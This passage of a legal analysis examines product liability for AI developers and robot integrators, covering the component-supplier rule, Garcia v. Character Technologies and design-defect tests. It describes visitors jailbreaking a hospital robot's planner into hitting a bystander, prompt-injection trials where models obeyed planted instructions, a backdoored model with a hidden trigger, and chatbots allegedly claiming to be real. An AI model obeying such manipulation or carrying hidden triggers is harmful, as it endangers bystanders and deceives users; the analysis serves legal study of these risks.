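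A planner's output may well consist of words, such as an instruction to go to the end of a corridor, but the integrator's software turned those words into motor commands, and a cart hit a bystander. The bystander never read the words, and they didn't persuade anyone. The developer of a vision-language-action (VLA) model has even less basis for calling its output speech, because the model outputs robot actions directly.

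Goldman takes a much stricter view in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that intangible things should never be products and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app expresses. The second objection has some force against a chatbot, whose whole purpose is conversation, but little against a planner, because an engineer can describe the failure entirely in terms of where the robot went and how fast.

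### Free weights, private access and negligence

Even if a model is a product, product liability applies only to someone who sells it or distributes it commercially. Ramakrishnan argues that this leaves gaps. A company that gives away a model's weights to increase demand for something else it sells has arguably distributed them commercially. A developer that releases weights without any commercial motive almost certainly has not. The same is true of a developer that privately gives a trusted outside group a copy for safety testing, even if the developer failed to vet the group and a member steals the model.

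Google's early-access programme for its on-device VLA probably falls between these examples. The partners get access privately, but Google presumably hopes some will become paying customers. The gap doesn't arise in the base case, where the integrator pays for access. It could arise in variant A if the integrator downloaded the weights for free.

Ramakrishnan sees a problem with extending product liability to models released for free. Product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who puts a free model into a small public app would be liable for a flaw in the original model, which seems harsh.

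Negligence remains available in all these situations, unless a court decides for policy reasons that the developer owed no duty of care. It also covers failures unrelated to design, such as Ramakrishnan's example of employees who fail to monitor how customers use a model. If the developer's filters had flagged visitors jailbreaking delivery robots for three weeks and nobody had read the alerts, the developer could be negligent even if the model were as well designed as any on the market.

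A bystander who fails to show that the model is a product can still win a negligence claim, but has to prove that the developer was careless. In 2023, a California judge held that social media platforms are not products but allowed negligence claims to continue. McWaters and Stubblefield report that in March 2026 a jury in a social media case found the companies negligent in designing and operating their platforms.

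### The rule for component suppliers

Assuming that the model is a product, the developer's liability depends mainly on section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under that section, a business that sells or distributes a component is liable for harm from the finished product on either of two grounds:

- **Defective component:** the component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
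- **Substantial participation:** the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration makes the finished product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

If neither ground applies, the supplier isn't liable under the section, however dangerous the finished product is. The Restatement isn't law, but courts in several states, including California and Florida, have adopted or relied on this part of it.

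According to the official commentary on the rule, which the Supreme Court of California quoted in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016), it would be "unjust and inefficient" to make a supplier pay when a sound component becomes dangerous only because of how another company used it. The supplier would have to scrutinise a product it had no role in developing, and acquire enough expertise to second-guess the company already responsible for it.

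That reasoning fits the running case fairly well. A developer serving 50 integrators would have to examine 50 robot designs, along with the designs of every other customer that connects the model to heavy machinery. But the reasoning doesn't excuse the developer from examining its own model, which it has to do only once for all its customers.

Under the commentary, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a part to perform specifically in the finished product, helps modify the finished product to accept the part, or plays a large role in choosing the part. Neither building a component to the buyer's specifications nor giving technical advice about it is enough by itself. A developer therefore probably participates substantially if its engineers decide which of a robot's sensors can issue commands, but probably not if it only answers support emails about its programming interface.

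### Valves, foundry dust and raw asbestos

The best-known component cases involve much older technology, and courts will have to reason from them by analogy.

Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier in the 1960s and died of mesothelioma, an asbestos-related cancer, about 40 years later. His family sued Crane and Warren, which had made valves and pumps for the ship. But the asbestos dust had come from insulation and replacement parts that other companies had made. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), the Supreme Court of California ruled for Crane and Warren. It held that a manufacturer isn't liable for harm from another manufacturer's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. The companies weren't liable just because they could have foreseen workers using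 asbestos with their equipment.

A developer could cite *O'Neil* if the model had sent a safe plan and the robot's brakes had failed. It would help the developer much less in the running case, where the model produced the dangerous plan. The pumps and valves in *O'Neil* could run without asbestos, so the judges left open what would happen if a product needed a defective part to work. That question could matter to integrators, because a robot that can't plan without a foundation model is much closer to that situation.

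In *Ramos*, by contrast, the court held that the component rule did not protect the suppliers. Flavio Ramos worked in a metal foundry and developed a lung disease, allegedly from the fumes and dust of the metal, plaster, sand and other materials that the defendants had supplied. The court declined to apply the rule because the materials had allegedly hurt Ramos directly while he used them as the suppliers intended, rather than through a finished product. To win, Ramos still had to prove that the materials were defective or that the suppliers had failed to give adequate warnings.

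The bystander will say that the model, too, did its harm while the integrator was using it as intended. The developer will answer that a finished robot hit the bystander, and on that point the developer's argument is stronger. But the bystander could cite the court's description of the rule in *Ramos* as protecting a supplier whose component is "changed or transformed" on its way into a different finished product. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers in the same form for every customer. The developer could reply that a valve also changes little when it is bolted to a pipe, and no court seems to have decided what counts as "changed or transformed".

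*Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) concerns the duty to warn. According to *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine* (La Fetra, 2016), Special Electric brokered the sale of raw asbestos from a South African mine to Johns-Manville, which used it in pipe. William Webb handled the pipe at work and developed mesothelioma. The California Supreme Court restored a jury verdict against Special Electric, although the broker never possessed the asbestos.

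The court also accepted that a supplier can sometimes leave the warning to its customer. According to Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast May 24, 2016* (2016), the supplier must have adequately warned the buyer, or have known that the buyer was sophisticated and was or should have been aware of the specific danger. In either case, the supplier must also have reasonably relied on the buyer to pass on suitable warnings. Goldberg Segalla, another law firm, explains that Special Electric's defence failed because it had not shown that it relied on Johns-Manville in this way. The court was also troubled by how little evidence there was that Special Electric had regularly warned Johns-Manville.

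A developer that wants this defence should be able to produce a document warning integrators that visitors can jailbreak the planner and that a robot needs a guard. Even then, relying on an integrator becomes hard to justify once the developer's own logs show that the integrator's robots have no guard. *Webb* has a limited role, however, because the judges considered only warnings, and a warning would have done little to protect a hospital visitor standing in the way of a cart.

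In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered facts similar to those in *O'Neil* but was harder on the manufacturers. They had supplied the navy with equipment that needed asbestos parts, which the navy added later. The court held that a manufacturer must warn of the danger when its product requires a part added later, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The ruling binds courts only in maritime cases, so a state court deciding a hospital injury could follow *O'Neil* instead.

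*DeVries* probably creates more liability risk for the integrator than for the developer, because the robot needs a model but a general-purpose model works without a robot. An integrator that sold a robot designed to accept any planner could have a duty to warn about the dangers of planners that the hospital installed later. The anonymous case library also suggests that *DeVries* could make developers liable for modified versions of their models. The comparison is loose, since a model doesn't require anyone to modify it.

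### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia* is the main decision so far to apply the component rule to a language model, though the harm came through conversation, not a robot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind the Character.AI app), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Her complaint alleged that he had become addicted to the app's chatbots, which imitated people and often insisted that they were real.

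The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. On May 21, 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to continue, including product liability and negligence. Neither side had yet proved how the app worked or what Google had contributed.

The judge treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, but not so far as they arose from the ideas it expressed. Garcia complained about sexual and suicidal conversations, but also about design defects such as the lack of age checks, the lack of tools for reporting problems or excluding indecent content, and the decision to give the characters human mannerisms. The ruling does not go as far as treating every language model as a product.

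The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. Goldman calls this plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. The dispute is important for chatbots, but a court could agree with Goldman and still allow a claim over a robot's movements.

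The ruling on Google is more important here. Google argued that none of its own parts had gone into the app and that it had not substantially participated in any integration. The judge applied the same two grounds as section 5 and found the following allegations sufficient:

- Shazeer and De Freitas had developed an earlier language model, LaMDA, at Google, where the model underlying Character.AI was "invented and initially built".
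- Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development.
- Google had provided cloud computing and specialised chips, without which the app could not have existed as a product.
- The model's humanlike qualities had made the app defective once Character Technologies integrated the model, and had caused Sewell's death.

Under the judge's reasoning, however, the use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not have made Google a component supplier. The judge also contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a company in an earlier case, which had worked with the carmaker Saturn on the design of its seats. That company's work was not substantial participation, because most components are designed to work inside some finished product.

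Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The judge let this claim proceed too, citing allegations that internal research had examined the dangers of Google's models and that Google had tailored cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. A developer that offers the same model to everyone on the same terms could argue that it gave no such tailored help. But internal test results showing that the model would drive robots into people could be damaging evidence of what the developer knew.

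Goldman reads the component ruling as suggesting that any company offering a model for others to build on could be strictly liable for whatever results. If so, developers might stop letting outsiders build on their models. The ruling doesn't go quite that far, because Garcia had alleged a close and unusual relationship in which Google helped to create the model, supplied computing power and later rehired the founders. But Goldman's concern has some basis, because the judge counted supplying computing power towards substantial participation, and every developer of a hosted model does that.

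Google disputed the underlying facts, and a spokesperson said that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants seek an early appeal, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided the dispute. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case, leaving 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. ABC 17 News reported that the settlement covered Google, the founders and Character Technologies, that the defendants had settled four other cases, and that the terms were not immediately available.

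A lawyer for the bystander can therefore cite *Garcia* as one federal trial judge's view of what a plaintiff must allege under Florida law. No court found that Google supplied a component, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. More decisions may follow from California, where the courts have grouped several suits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", though the title doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

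### Botero Arcila's factors

In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), Beatriz Botero Arcila, a professor at Sciences Po Law School, draws on the older component cases to propose five factors for courts to consider when several companies have contributed to an AI system. The table applies them to the running case.

| Factor | Base case | Variant A: integrator fine-tunes and runs the model | Variant B: developer helps to build the robot |
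|---|---|---|---|
| Relative expertise | The developer knows the model and the integrator knows the robot | The integrator knows the robot and should know what its fine-tuning changed | The developer knows the model and much about the robot |
| When safety measures are most efficient | During training for better refusals; during integration for a guard | After fine-tuning, when the integrator can test the final version | During the joint design work |
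| Context of deployment | The integrator chose to sell to hospitals | The integrator chose to sell to hospitals | Both companies knew that the model would move a robot |
| Whether the supplier should foresee the use and risk | It should foresee robots in general, but perhaps not this one | Depends on how the developer described and licensed the weights | Yes |
| Participation in the harmful outcome | The developer's servers produced the plan | The developer did nothing after releasing the weights | The developer's servers produced the plan and its staff helped to build the robot |

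The factors favour holding the developer liable in variant B and weigh against it in variant A. They are less decisive in the base case. Because Botero Arcila's list gives the factors no fixed weights, two judges could agree on every cell in the middle of the table and still disagree about whether the developer should pay.

In a related report for Mozilla, Botero Arcila proposes a baseline in which companies along the chain share responsibility if an injured person can show that they were at fault. The injured person would have easier access to evidence, and the burden of proof would be lighter or shifted. Stricter liability would apply in some cases. The factors can therefore be applied without assuming that every developer should face strict liability.

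### A harmless part or a flawed one

The developer's liability in the base case depends largely on how the model is described. The developer will say that it supplied a sound general-purpose component, which the integrator made dangerous by attaching it to a heavy robot with an open microphone. The bystander will say that the component was already flawed because it could be manipulated into hurting people.

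Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, has made the best-known version of the developer's argument. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of large models, and argued that rules and liability should apply to applications. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. In his view, it would make little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb, and a maker held responsible might stop selling useful motors.

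The argument fits the reasons behind section 5 well. A model that follows an odd request in a word processor may produce only a rude poem, but the same compliance becomes dangerous when the integrator puts the model in a mobile robot and lets any visitor speak to it. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, sees the same pattern in *Garcia*, where a humanlike manner, common and often harmless in chatbots, allegedly became a defect in a particular product. Under the component rule, the supplier of a harmless part is liable for such a defect only if it substantially participated in the integration.

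A motor maker is liable if the motor itself is defective, and a motor that started whenever a stranger talked to it would seem defective. Courts can apply the usual design tests to a component. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products liability* describes a California case in which the airbag supplier Autoliv argued that the test weighing a design's risks against its benefits didn't apply to component makers. The court rejected the argument because the alleged defect was in the component.

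Evidence also suggests that susceptibility to manipulation depends at least partly on the model. In Chepuri and Srivastava's prompt-injection trials, one model followed the planted instructions far more often than the other. Both had the same job in the same experiment, so the robot's design can't explain the difference. An integrator that bought the more susceptible model could reasonably complain that it had received a worse component.

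Still, both models failed sometimes, and a part isn't defective merely because it is imperfect. The design tests address whether a developer could reasonably have done better. But the experiment undermines the idea that a general model has no safety properties until someone builds an application with it.

Both descriptions can also be true. The model may be too easy to jailbreak, and the robot may be badly designed because it takes orders from anyone within earshot and has no guard. If both flaws contributed to the collision, the developer can be liable for the first and the integrator for the robot as a whole. Ng's position is best read as a proposal about where the law should place responsibility, since American component law has never given suppliers so complete an exemption.

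### The base case

The bystander would struggle to show substantial participation in the base case. The developer sold the integrator ordinary access to a general model, and nothing suggests that the developer's staff worked on the robot. The bystander could borrow from *Garcia* and argue that the robot can't plan a delivery without the developer's servers. But every customer's product depends on those servers in the same way, and Google's alleged relationship with Character Technologies was much closer than the developer's relationship with the integrator.

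So the claim would probably rest on a defect in the model itself. That claim would be plausible, particularly if the visitor used a crude jailbreak that competing models resisted, but not easy to win. Negligence would be a useful second claim if the developer had ignored reports of similar attacks.

The developer's financial exposure depends heavily on whether it is held liable for substantial participation or for a defect in the model. Substantial participation makes it liable only for robots it helped to build, which with one integrator means two injuries and $4 million in damages a year. A defect in the model is present in all 500,000 robots, so the developer could face claims over all 100 injuries and $200 million a year, before damages are divided with the integrators. Other courts wouldn't have to follow the first verdict, but it could encourage claims from people injured by the other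 49 integrators' robots.

### Variant A: the integrator changes the model

When the integrator downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, the developer can argue that the component that hurt the bystander was no longer the one it supplied. Product liability traditionally requires a product to reach its user without substantial change. The bystander can answer that developers release weights so that others can adapt them, so the developer should have expected fine-tuning alone. A court would then ask whether the flaw was in the original model or came from the modification.

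An expert could test whether the weakness came from the developer or the integrator by repeating the visitor's words to the original model and to the integrator's modified version. If both obey, the weakness probably came from the developer. If only the modified version obeys, the integrator probably created it. The results are harder to interpret when both obey only some of the time. Suppose the original obeys in 20 of 100 trials, the modified version obeys in 80, and any attack that works on the original also works on the modified version. Fine-tuning then accounts for 60 of the 80 successful attacks, or 75%. Since a bystander normally has to show that a defect more likely than not caused the injury, this result would badly weaken the claim against the developer. It wouldn't help the integrator, which sold the finished robot and is responsible for its defects whatever their source.

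A third organisation may do the fine-tuning. Suppose a university laboratory downloads open weights, trains them on its own recordings of robots and carelessly removes most of the model's refusals. It posts the result online for free, and the integrator builds it into the hospital robot. On Ramakrishnan's reasoning about free releases, the university would almost certainly not face product liability, because it distributed nothing commercially. It could still be negligent if it should have tested the model or warned people about what it had removed. The original developer would have a good defence if its version would have refused the visitor. The integrator would again be strictly liable for the robot, and would have little chance of recovering the money from the university under a contract, since the two probably had none beyond the licence.

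### Variant B: the developer helps to build the robot

Here the bystander has a much better argument that the developer substantially participated, since the developer sold the model specifically for robots and sent staff to help put it into this one. Both facts resemble the commentary's examples. The developer would also find it hard to call the model a general part like Ng's motor, because it marketed the model as the part that determines where a robot goes.

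Participation makes the developer liable only if the integration made the robot defective, so what the staff worked on would matter. If they had only tuned the model to produce neater plans, the developer could cite the Saturn seat case, where working with the carmaker on the component was not enough. If they had agreed to pass every voice near the robot straight to the planner, or had advised against a guard because it slowed deliveries, the developer would have helped to create the defect. Courts will probably decide this from emails, meeting notes and shared code, which are easier to explain to a jury than a model's weights.

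Google's published example code and prompts for ER 2 do not meet this threshold on their own, because they are the same for every robot builder and look more like technical advice. A developer could meet it without noticing, however, if its engineers began by answering questions about the examples and ended up rewriting the integrator's control software.

### Variant E: the model contains a backdoor

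The bystander has the clearest claim for a defective component when the backdoor was already in the model at release. The developer can't easily say that the integrator made a harmless part dangerous, and the integrator had no realistic way to find the backdoor through ordinary testing.

The bystander might even call the backdoor a manufacturing defect, because the developer never intended its model to contain a hidden trigger. It also looks like a design defect, since every copy of the model would contain it, but a bad batch of steel can weaken every car in a production run without becoming part of the intended design. Courts haven't settled how the distinction between manufacturing and design defects applies to model weights. The bystander would have good reason to argue for a manufacturing defect, because that claim doesn't require proof that a safer design was available.

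If the backdoor entered during the integrator's fine-tuning, the developer supplied a clean component and should not be liable for it under section 5. If it came in a third-party add-on that the integrator bought, the add-on's seller is also a component supplier, and the add-on was defective when it left the seller. If the add-on was free and anonymous, the integrator may be the only party left to sue. The comparison between the developer's original file and the one on the robot is then especially valuable, because it could decide whether the developer is a defendant at all.

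## Testing the model and the robot for a design defect

In the base case, the bystander's claim against the developer probably depends on a defect in the model, and the claim against the integrator on a defect in the robot. One product can be defective when the other is not. A robot can be badly designed even if it contains the model most resistant to manipulation on the market, and a robot with an easily jailbroken model can still be reasonably safe because it has a guard and moves slowly.

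### The two tests and who has to prove what

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the test to the Restatement (Second) of Torts in 1965, when most cases concerned manufacturing defects, such as a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded because of a hairline fracture. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a standard jury instruction, covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a company can't avoid the test just by showing that someone misused its robot.

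Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a safer one was available at a cost justified by the harm it would prevent. The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, requires the plaintiff to identify a "reasonable alternative design" and show that its omission left the product not reasonably safe. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, the relevant factors include the size of the foreseeable risk and the alternative's effect on cost, function and product life. Consumer expectations are another factor, but not a separate test for defectiveness.

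Scholars disagree about which approach most states follow. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, defend the reasonable alternative design requirement they helped to draft and call it the majority position. Sharkey writes that few courts have adopted it, although most use some form of risk-utility test. NYU Law's casebook *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* states that most courts have built risk-utility analysis into the consumer expectations test. For the bystander, the law of the state that governs the claim matters more than which approach most states follow.

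California is generous to plaintiffs. The bystander can argue for either test, but the trial judge decides case by case whether risk-utility should replace consumer expectations. Appeal courts give judges considerable leeway in that decision, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*. Under the risk-utility instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the bystander has to prove only that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under consumer expectations, the company can't use that argument as a defence, according to CLM's *CALIFORNIA PRODUCT LIABILITY RESOURCES*.

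Texas is much harder on plaintiffs. By statute, they must prove that there was a feasible, safer alternative design that would likely have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court lets a plaintiff use the consumer-expectations test, the risk-utility test, or both. The consumer-expectations test there requires a danger that is "unknowable and unacceptable" to the average consumer, which could become harder to prove as jailbreaks become common knowledge. A plaintiff who chooses risk-utility has to prove the risks and benefits, although White and Williams' *Pennsylvania's Supreme Court Clarifies Pennsylvania's Strict Liability Standard* noted that the court had left open how that burden would work in practice. Nevada has long used the consumer-expectations test, according to CALI's teaching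 text *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*.

In Arizona, where Trudy Perez is suing Starship, lower courts had followed the Restatement (Third), according to an older survey by the pseudonymous legal blogger Bexis (2010). If the judge in her case does the same, Perez's lawyers will have to describe a safer robot, not just tell the jury that robots shouldn't reverse into people.

### What people expect of a robot and of a model

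The finished robot may well fail the consumer-expectations test. A jury can conclude without an engineer's testimony that a hospital delivery robot shouldn't drive a loaded cart into someone because another visitor told it to. The integrator will reply that ordinary people have no settled view of how well a robot should withstand a deliberate attack. A California judge who agreed could instruct the jury to apply the risk-utility test instead.

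It is also unclear whose expectations count, because the bystander isn't the consumer. Ramakrishnan discusses *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which a third party turned the company's fertiliser into a bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the victims' claim because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. An integrator could similarly argue that a hospital knew its robots took spoken orders from anyone. Ramakrishnan calls such results perverse, since the expectations at stake are the injured person's.

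This reasoning is an even bigger obstacle to a claim over the model. The developer's customer is the integrator, a robotics company whose engineers have probably read about jailbreaks, may have tried a few, and don't expect a model to refuse every time. Peck, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, predicts that hacking and over-the-air updates will push courts towards a test of reasonable consumer expectations and that the alternative-design requirement will not last long. That is plausible for cars and delivery robots, which the public meets every day, but it is harder to see how the test would work for a component that only engineers buy.

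### Whether leaving out the guard was a defect

Suppose the integrator could have fitted a guard that prevents 95% of the injuries in the running case and costs $150 per robot a year, or $1.5 million a year for the fleet of 10,000. Whether the guard is worth that much depends on how often the attacks succeed.

| Injuries a year (10,000 robots) | Expected harm | Harm the guard prevents | Cost of the guard | Net benefit |
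|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 5,000 robots | $4 million | $3.8 million | $1.5 million | $2.3 million |
| 1 per 12,667 robots | $1.58 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | About zero |
| 1 per 20,000 robots | $1 million | $0.95 million | $1.5 million | −$0.55 million |

Leaving the guard out looks like a design defect at the injury rate in the running case, but like a reasonable decision at a quarter of that rate. The middle row shows the break-even injury rate, which is the guard's cost divided by the harm it prevents per injury: 150 ÷ (0.95 × 2,000,000), or about 1 in 12,667.

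Expected harm in the first row is $400 per robot, so a $150 guard pays for itself if it prevents 37.5% of the injuries. RoboGuard did far better than that in simulation. A guard can also stop some of the robot's ordinary mistakes, a benefit that the table leaves out but a jury should probably count. If the $150 were a single payment for a robot that lasts five years, the guard would be worth fitting even in the bottom row.

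The injury rate is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody has a reliable figure for attacks on hospital robots. An integrator can't quickly estimate the rate from its own record. If injuries happen independently, a fleet with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 has about a 14% chance of no injuries in a year, while a fleet with the lower rate has about a 9% chance of two or more. The developer could get a better estimate by pooling reports from all 50 integrators, since it would expect about 100 injuries a year at the higher rate and 25 at the lower. Even that estimate could suddenly become outdated if someone posted a working jailbreak.

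An integrator unsure which rate was correct should still have fitted the guard if it saw even a one-in-five chance of the higher one. If *q* is the probability that the higher rate is correct, the guard breaks even when 3.8*q* + 0.95(1 − *q*) = 1.5, which gives *q* ≈ 0.19. In court, though, the burden of proof may matter more than this average. If the jury can't tell which rate is correct, the bystander probably loses in Texas and the integrator probably loses in California.

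The usefulness lost to false alarms can also reverse the result. In the first row, the guard's net benefit is $230 per robot a year. If each false alarm wastes $5 of staff time, 46 false alarms a year cancel that benefit. For a robot making 20 deliveries a day, that is about one false alarm in every 160 deliveries. An integrator defending its design and the bystander's expert would therefore both benefit from producing trial data from a real ward.

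Jurors may not treat the question as arithmetic. Writing as defence lawyers in *USA Trends and Developments*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) observe that plaintiffs increasingly build AI cases around the safeguards a company left out, and that companies have to justify their design choices to juries who have the benefit of hindsight. A spreadsheet showing that the integrator saved $1.5 million by accepting two injuries a year would strongly help the bystander's lawyer. But an integrator that never did the calculation would have trouble explaining why its design was reasonable.

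### The same sum for the model

The developer's calculation covers all 500,000 robots. At one injury per 5,000 robots, a change in training that prevented 30% of the injuries would save $60 million a year, which would pay for a lot of safety work. However, the developer would normally make the change for every customer, and a model that refuses more often will also refuse some legitimate requests from users such as chemistry teachers and crime novelists. A jury would have to decide whether preventing a few serious injuries justifies a minor inconvenience to many users.

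The developer might avoid much of that downside by applying the stricter behaviour only to robots. A hosted model can often detect that it is controlling a robot from the tools the integrator gives it, such as a navigation command. A bystander who could show that this was practical would have a much stronger case than one who argued that the model should be more cautious in every use.

The saving also depends on what the integrators do. If all 50 had fitted the 95% guard, five injuries a year would remain, and the same training change would save only $3 million. The developer will therefore urge the court to assume that integrators act sensibly. The bystander will answer that the developer knew, or could easily have found out, how many robots had no guard.

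### What counts as a reasonable alternative design for a model

No known training method stops every manipulation, but that is a limited defence because the bystander only has to identify a better design. Even the Texas statute accepts an alternative design that significantly reduces the risk.

It is harder to say what the developer designed. Ramakrishnan points out that developers find a model's weights through an automated process of trial and error, so the weights are "discovered rather than designed". The standing instructions that a developer writes for a model are clearly a design choice. A hidden weakness that more testing would have revealed is harder to describe as one, and a jury told to consider an "alternative design" may not know how to apply that concept to it. As Ramakrishnan acknowledges, Sharkey has argued elsewhere that choices such as how to clean the training data and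 how to test the model can support a product liability claim.

The most natural alternative design is a model with stronger refusals, since it requires no change to the robot. The bystander's expert could test the visitor's words on a rival model that was available at the time. A single refusal would prove little, because a visitor can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). At 2% per attempt, it is just under 10%.

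A change can also be well worth making but prevent too few injuries for the bystander to win. The 30% training improvement would have spared only three victims in ten, so an individual victim would struggle to show that it would probably have prevented their injury. Courts sometimes relax this requirement in negligence cases. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

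Separating trusted from untrusted input would help most in variant D. The developer can offer a separate channel for observations, but the integrator has to route text the camera captures through it.

A guard is easier to treat as an alternative design for the robot than for the model, except perhaps in variant B, where the developer's staff helped build the robot.

Force and speed limits work below the planner, so a manipulated plan can't override them unless the attacker also gets into the robot's control software. They can be very effective, because halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of a collision by three-quarters. Safer machines are also reaching the market. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes a robot that Agility Robotics designed to work close to people. A bystander could cite the robot as evidence that a safer design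 is feasible, though it is weak evidence about robots sold before September 2026, when Agility unveiled it.

Speed limits can weaken the case for a guard. Suppose a limit costs $40 per robot a year and prevents 60% of the injuries. It prevents $2.4 million in expected harm for $400,000, a better return than the guard's. That leaves $1.6 million in expected harm. A guard that prevents 95% of it saves $1.52 million, barely more than its $1.5 million cost. An integrator that had slowed its robots down would have a reasonable argument for leaving the guard out. The bystander should therefore compare the robot with several alternative designs, starting with the cheapest.

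Refusing all robotic uses is probably not a reasonable alternative, even though it would have prevented the injury. It would take the planner away from 500,000 robots, and in variant B it would eliminate the product the developer was selling. Ramakrishnan notes that courts seldom condemn a product without a safer alternative unless its social value is very low, and a hospital delivery robot is useful. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act, a proposed federal law, would also allow claims that a design was "manifestly unreasonable" but does not define the term.

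### When the safer design became possible

A company can defend itself by showing that the safer design wasn't feasible when it made the product. This is often called the state-of-the-art argument. An integrator that sold its robots in 2023 could say that nobody had yet demonstrated a guard like RoboGuard, but the argument is much weaker for a robot sold in late 2026. Showing that competitors left the guard out wouldn't be enough either, because a whole industry can lag behind what is feasible.

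For a hosted model, the date for judging whether a safer design was feasible is open to dispute, because the developer may have replaced the model several times since the hospital bought the robot. If last month's version produced the dangerous plan, the bystander can reasonably argue that feasibility should be judged as of last month. A developer that released weights and never updated them has a stronger argument for using the release date.

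Complying with government standards may also help a manufacturer. In a case against Honda, the Texas courts described a state rule that presumes a manufacturer isn't liable for a design that met the federal safety standard for the risk in question. The plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing the standard was inadequate. The rule probably wouldn't help either company in the running case, since there appears to be no federal standard for how well a delivery robot must resist manipulation.

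### Warnings, and duties after the sale

Warnings are easy to give, so a company that gave none has little excuse. The Restatement (Third), as described on Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, treats a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the risk must have been known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when the company made or sold the product. Researchers had jailbroken commercial robots by 2024, so a company selling one today would struggle to argue that the risk was unknown.

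A company can still be liable for a bad design even if it gave a good warning. According to the official commentary on the Restatement (Third), a company that can reasonably design a risk out of a product should do so rather than warn about it. In the running case, a notice on the robot saying that it obeys anyone who speaks to it would help the attacker more than the bystander.

Warnings to the hospital are more useful. The integrator could explain how to restrict voice commands and why staff should leave the guard on, and this might have prevented the injury in variant C. To win a failure-to-warn claim, the bystander would have to show that the hospital would have followed the warning if it had received one. Ramakrishnan describes a "heeding presumption" that some courts use to ease this burden.

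Section 10 of the Restatement (Third), which Sharkey discusses, requires a seller to give a warning after the sale if it knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk and a reasonable seller would give one. A reasonable seller would do so when it can identify the people who need the warning, they are likely to be unaware of the danger, the warning can reach them, and the risk justifies the effort. An integrator that has a customer list and learns of a serious new jailbreak easily meets all four conditions. The developer can warn its 50 integrators, though it may not know which hospitals they supply.

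A duty to fix the product is less certain. Under the Restatement, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless a government body orders a recall or the seller starts one voluntarily and handles it carelessly. That rule developed around machines that were expensive to recall. A developer can change a hosted model in an afternoon without touching a robot, and it supplies the model anew each time a robot queries it for a plan. If the developer knew of a reliable fix but kept serving the old version, the bystander could plead negligence, or argue that each new plan came from a product that was defective when the developer supplied it. Sharkey makes a similar point about developers who test a model before release, document the results and then ignore the risks that emerge in use.

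In variant A, the developer can only publish a warning and corrected weights for the integrator to install. An update that closes one jailbreak may open another or make the robot stop in a doorway, so a company that updates 500,000 robots without testing the change first could create a new defect in all of them at once.

### Three answers to an opaque model

Even with good records, an engineer may be unable to explain why a model obeyed one request and refused another. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many tort scholars expect this opacity to make it infeasible to prove negligence or a defect in most cases. They therefore favour making commercial distributors of AI pay for injuries regardless of fault. Geistfeld considers the usual reasoning biased towards that result, and other scholars think existing law is adequate.

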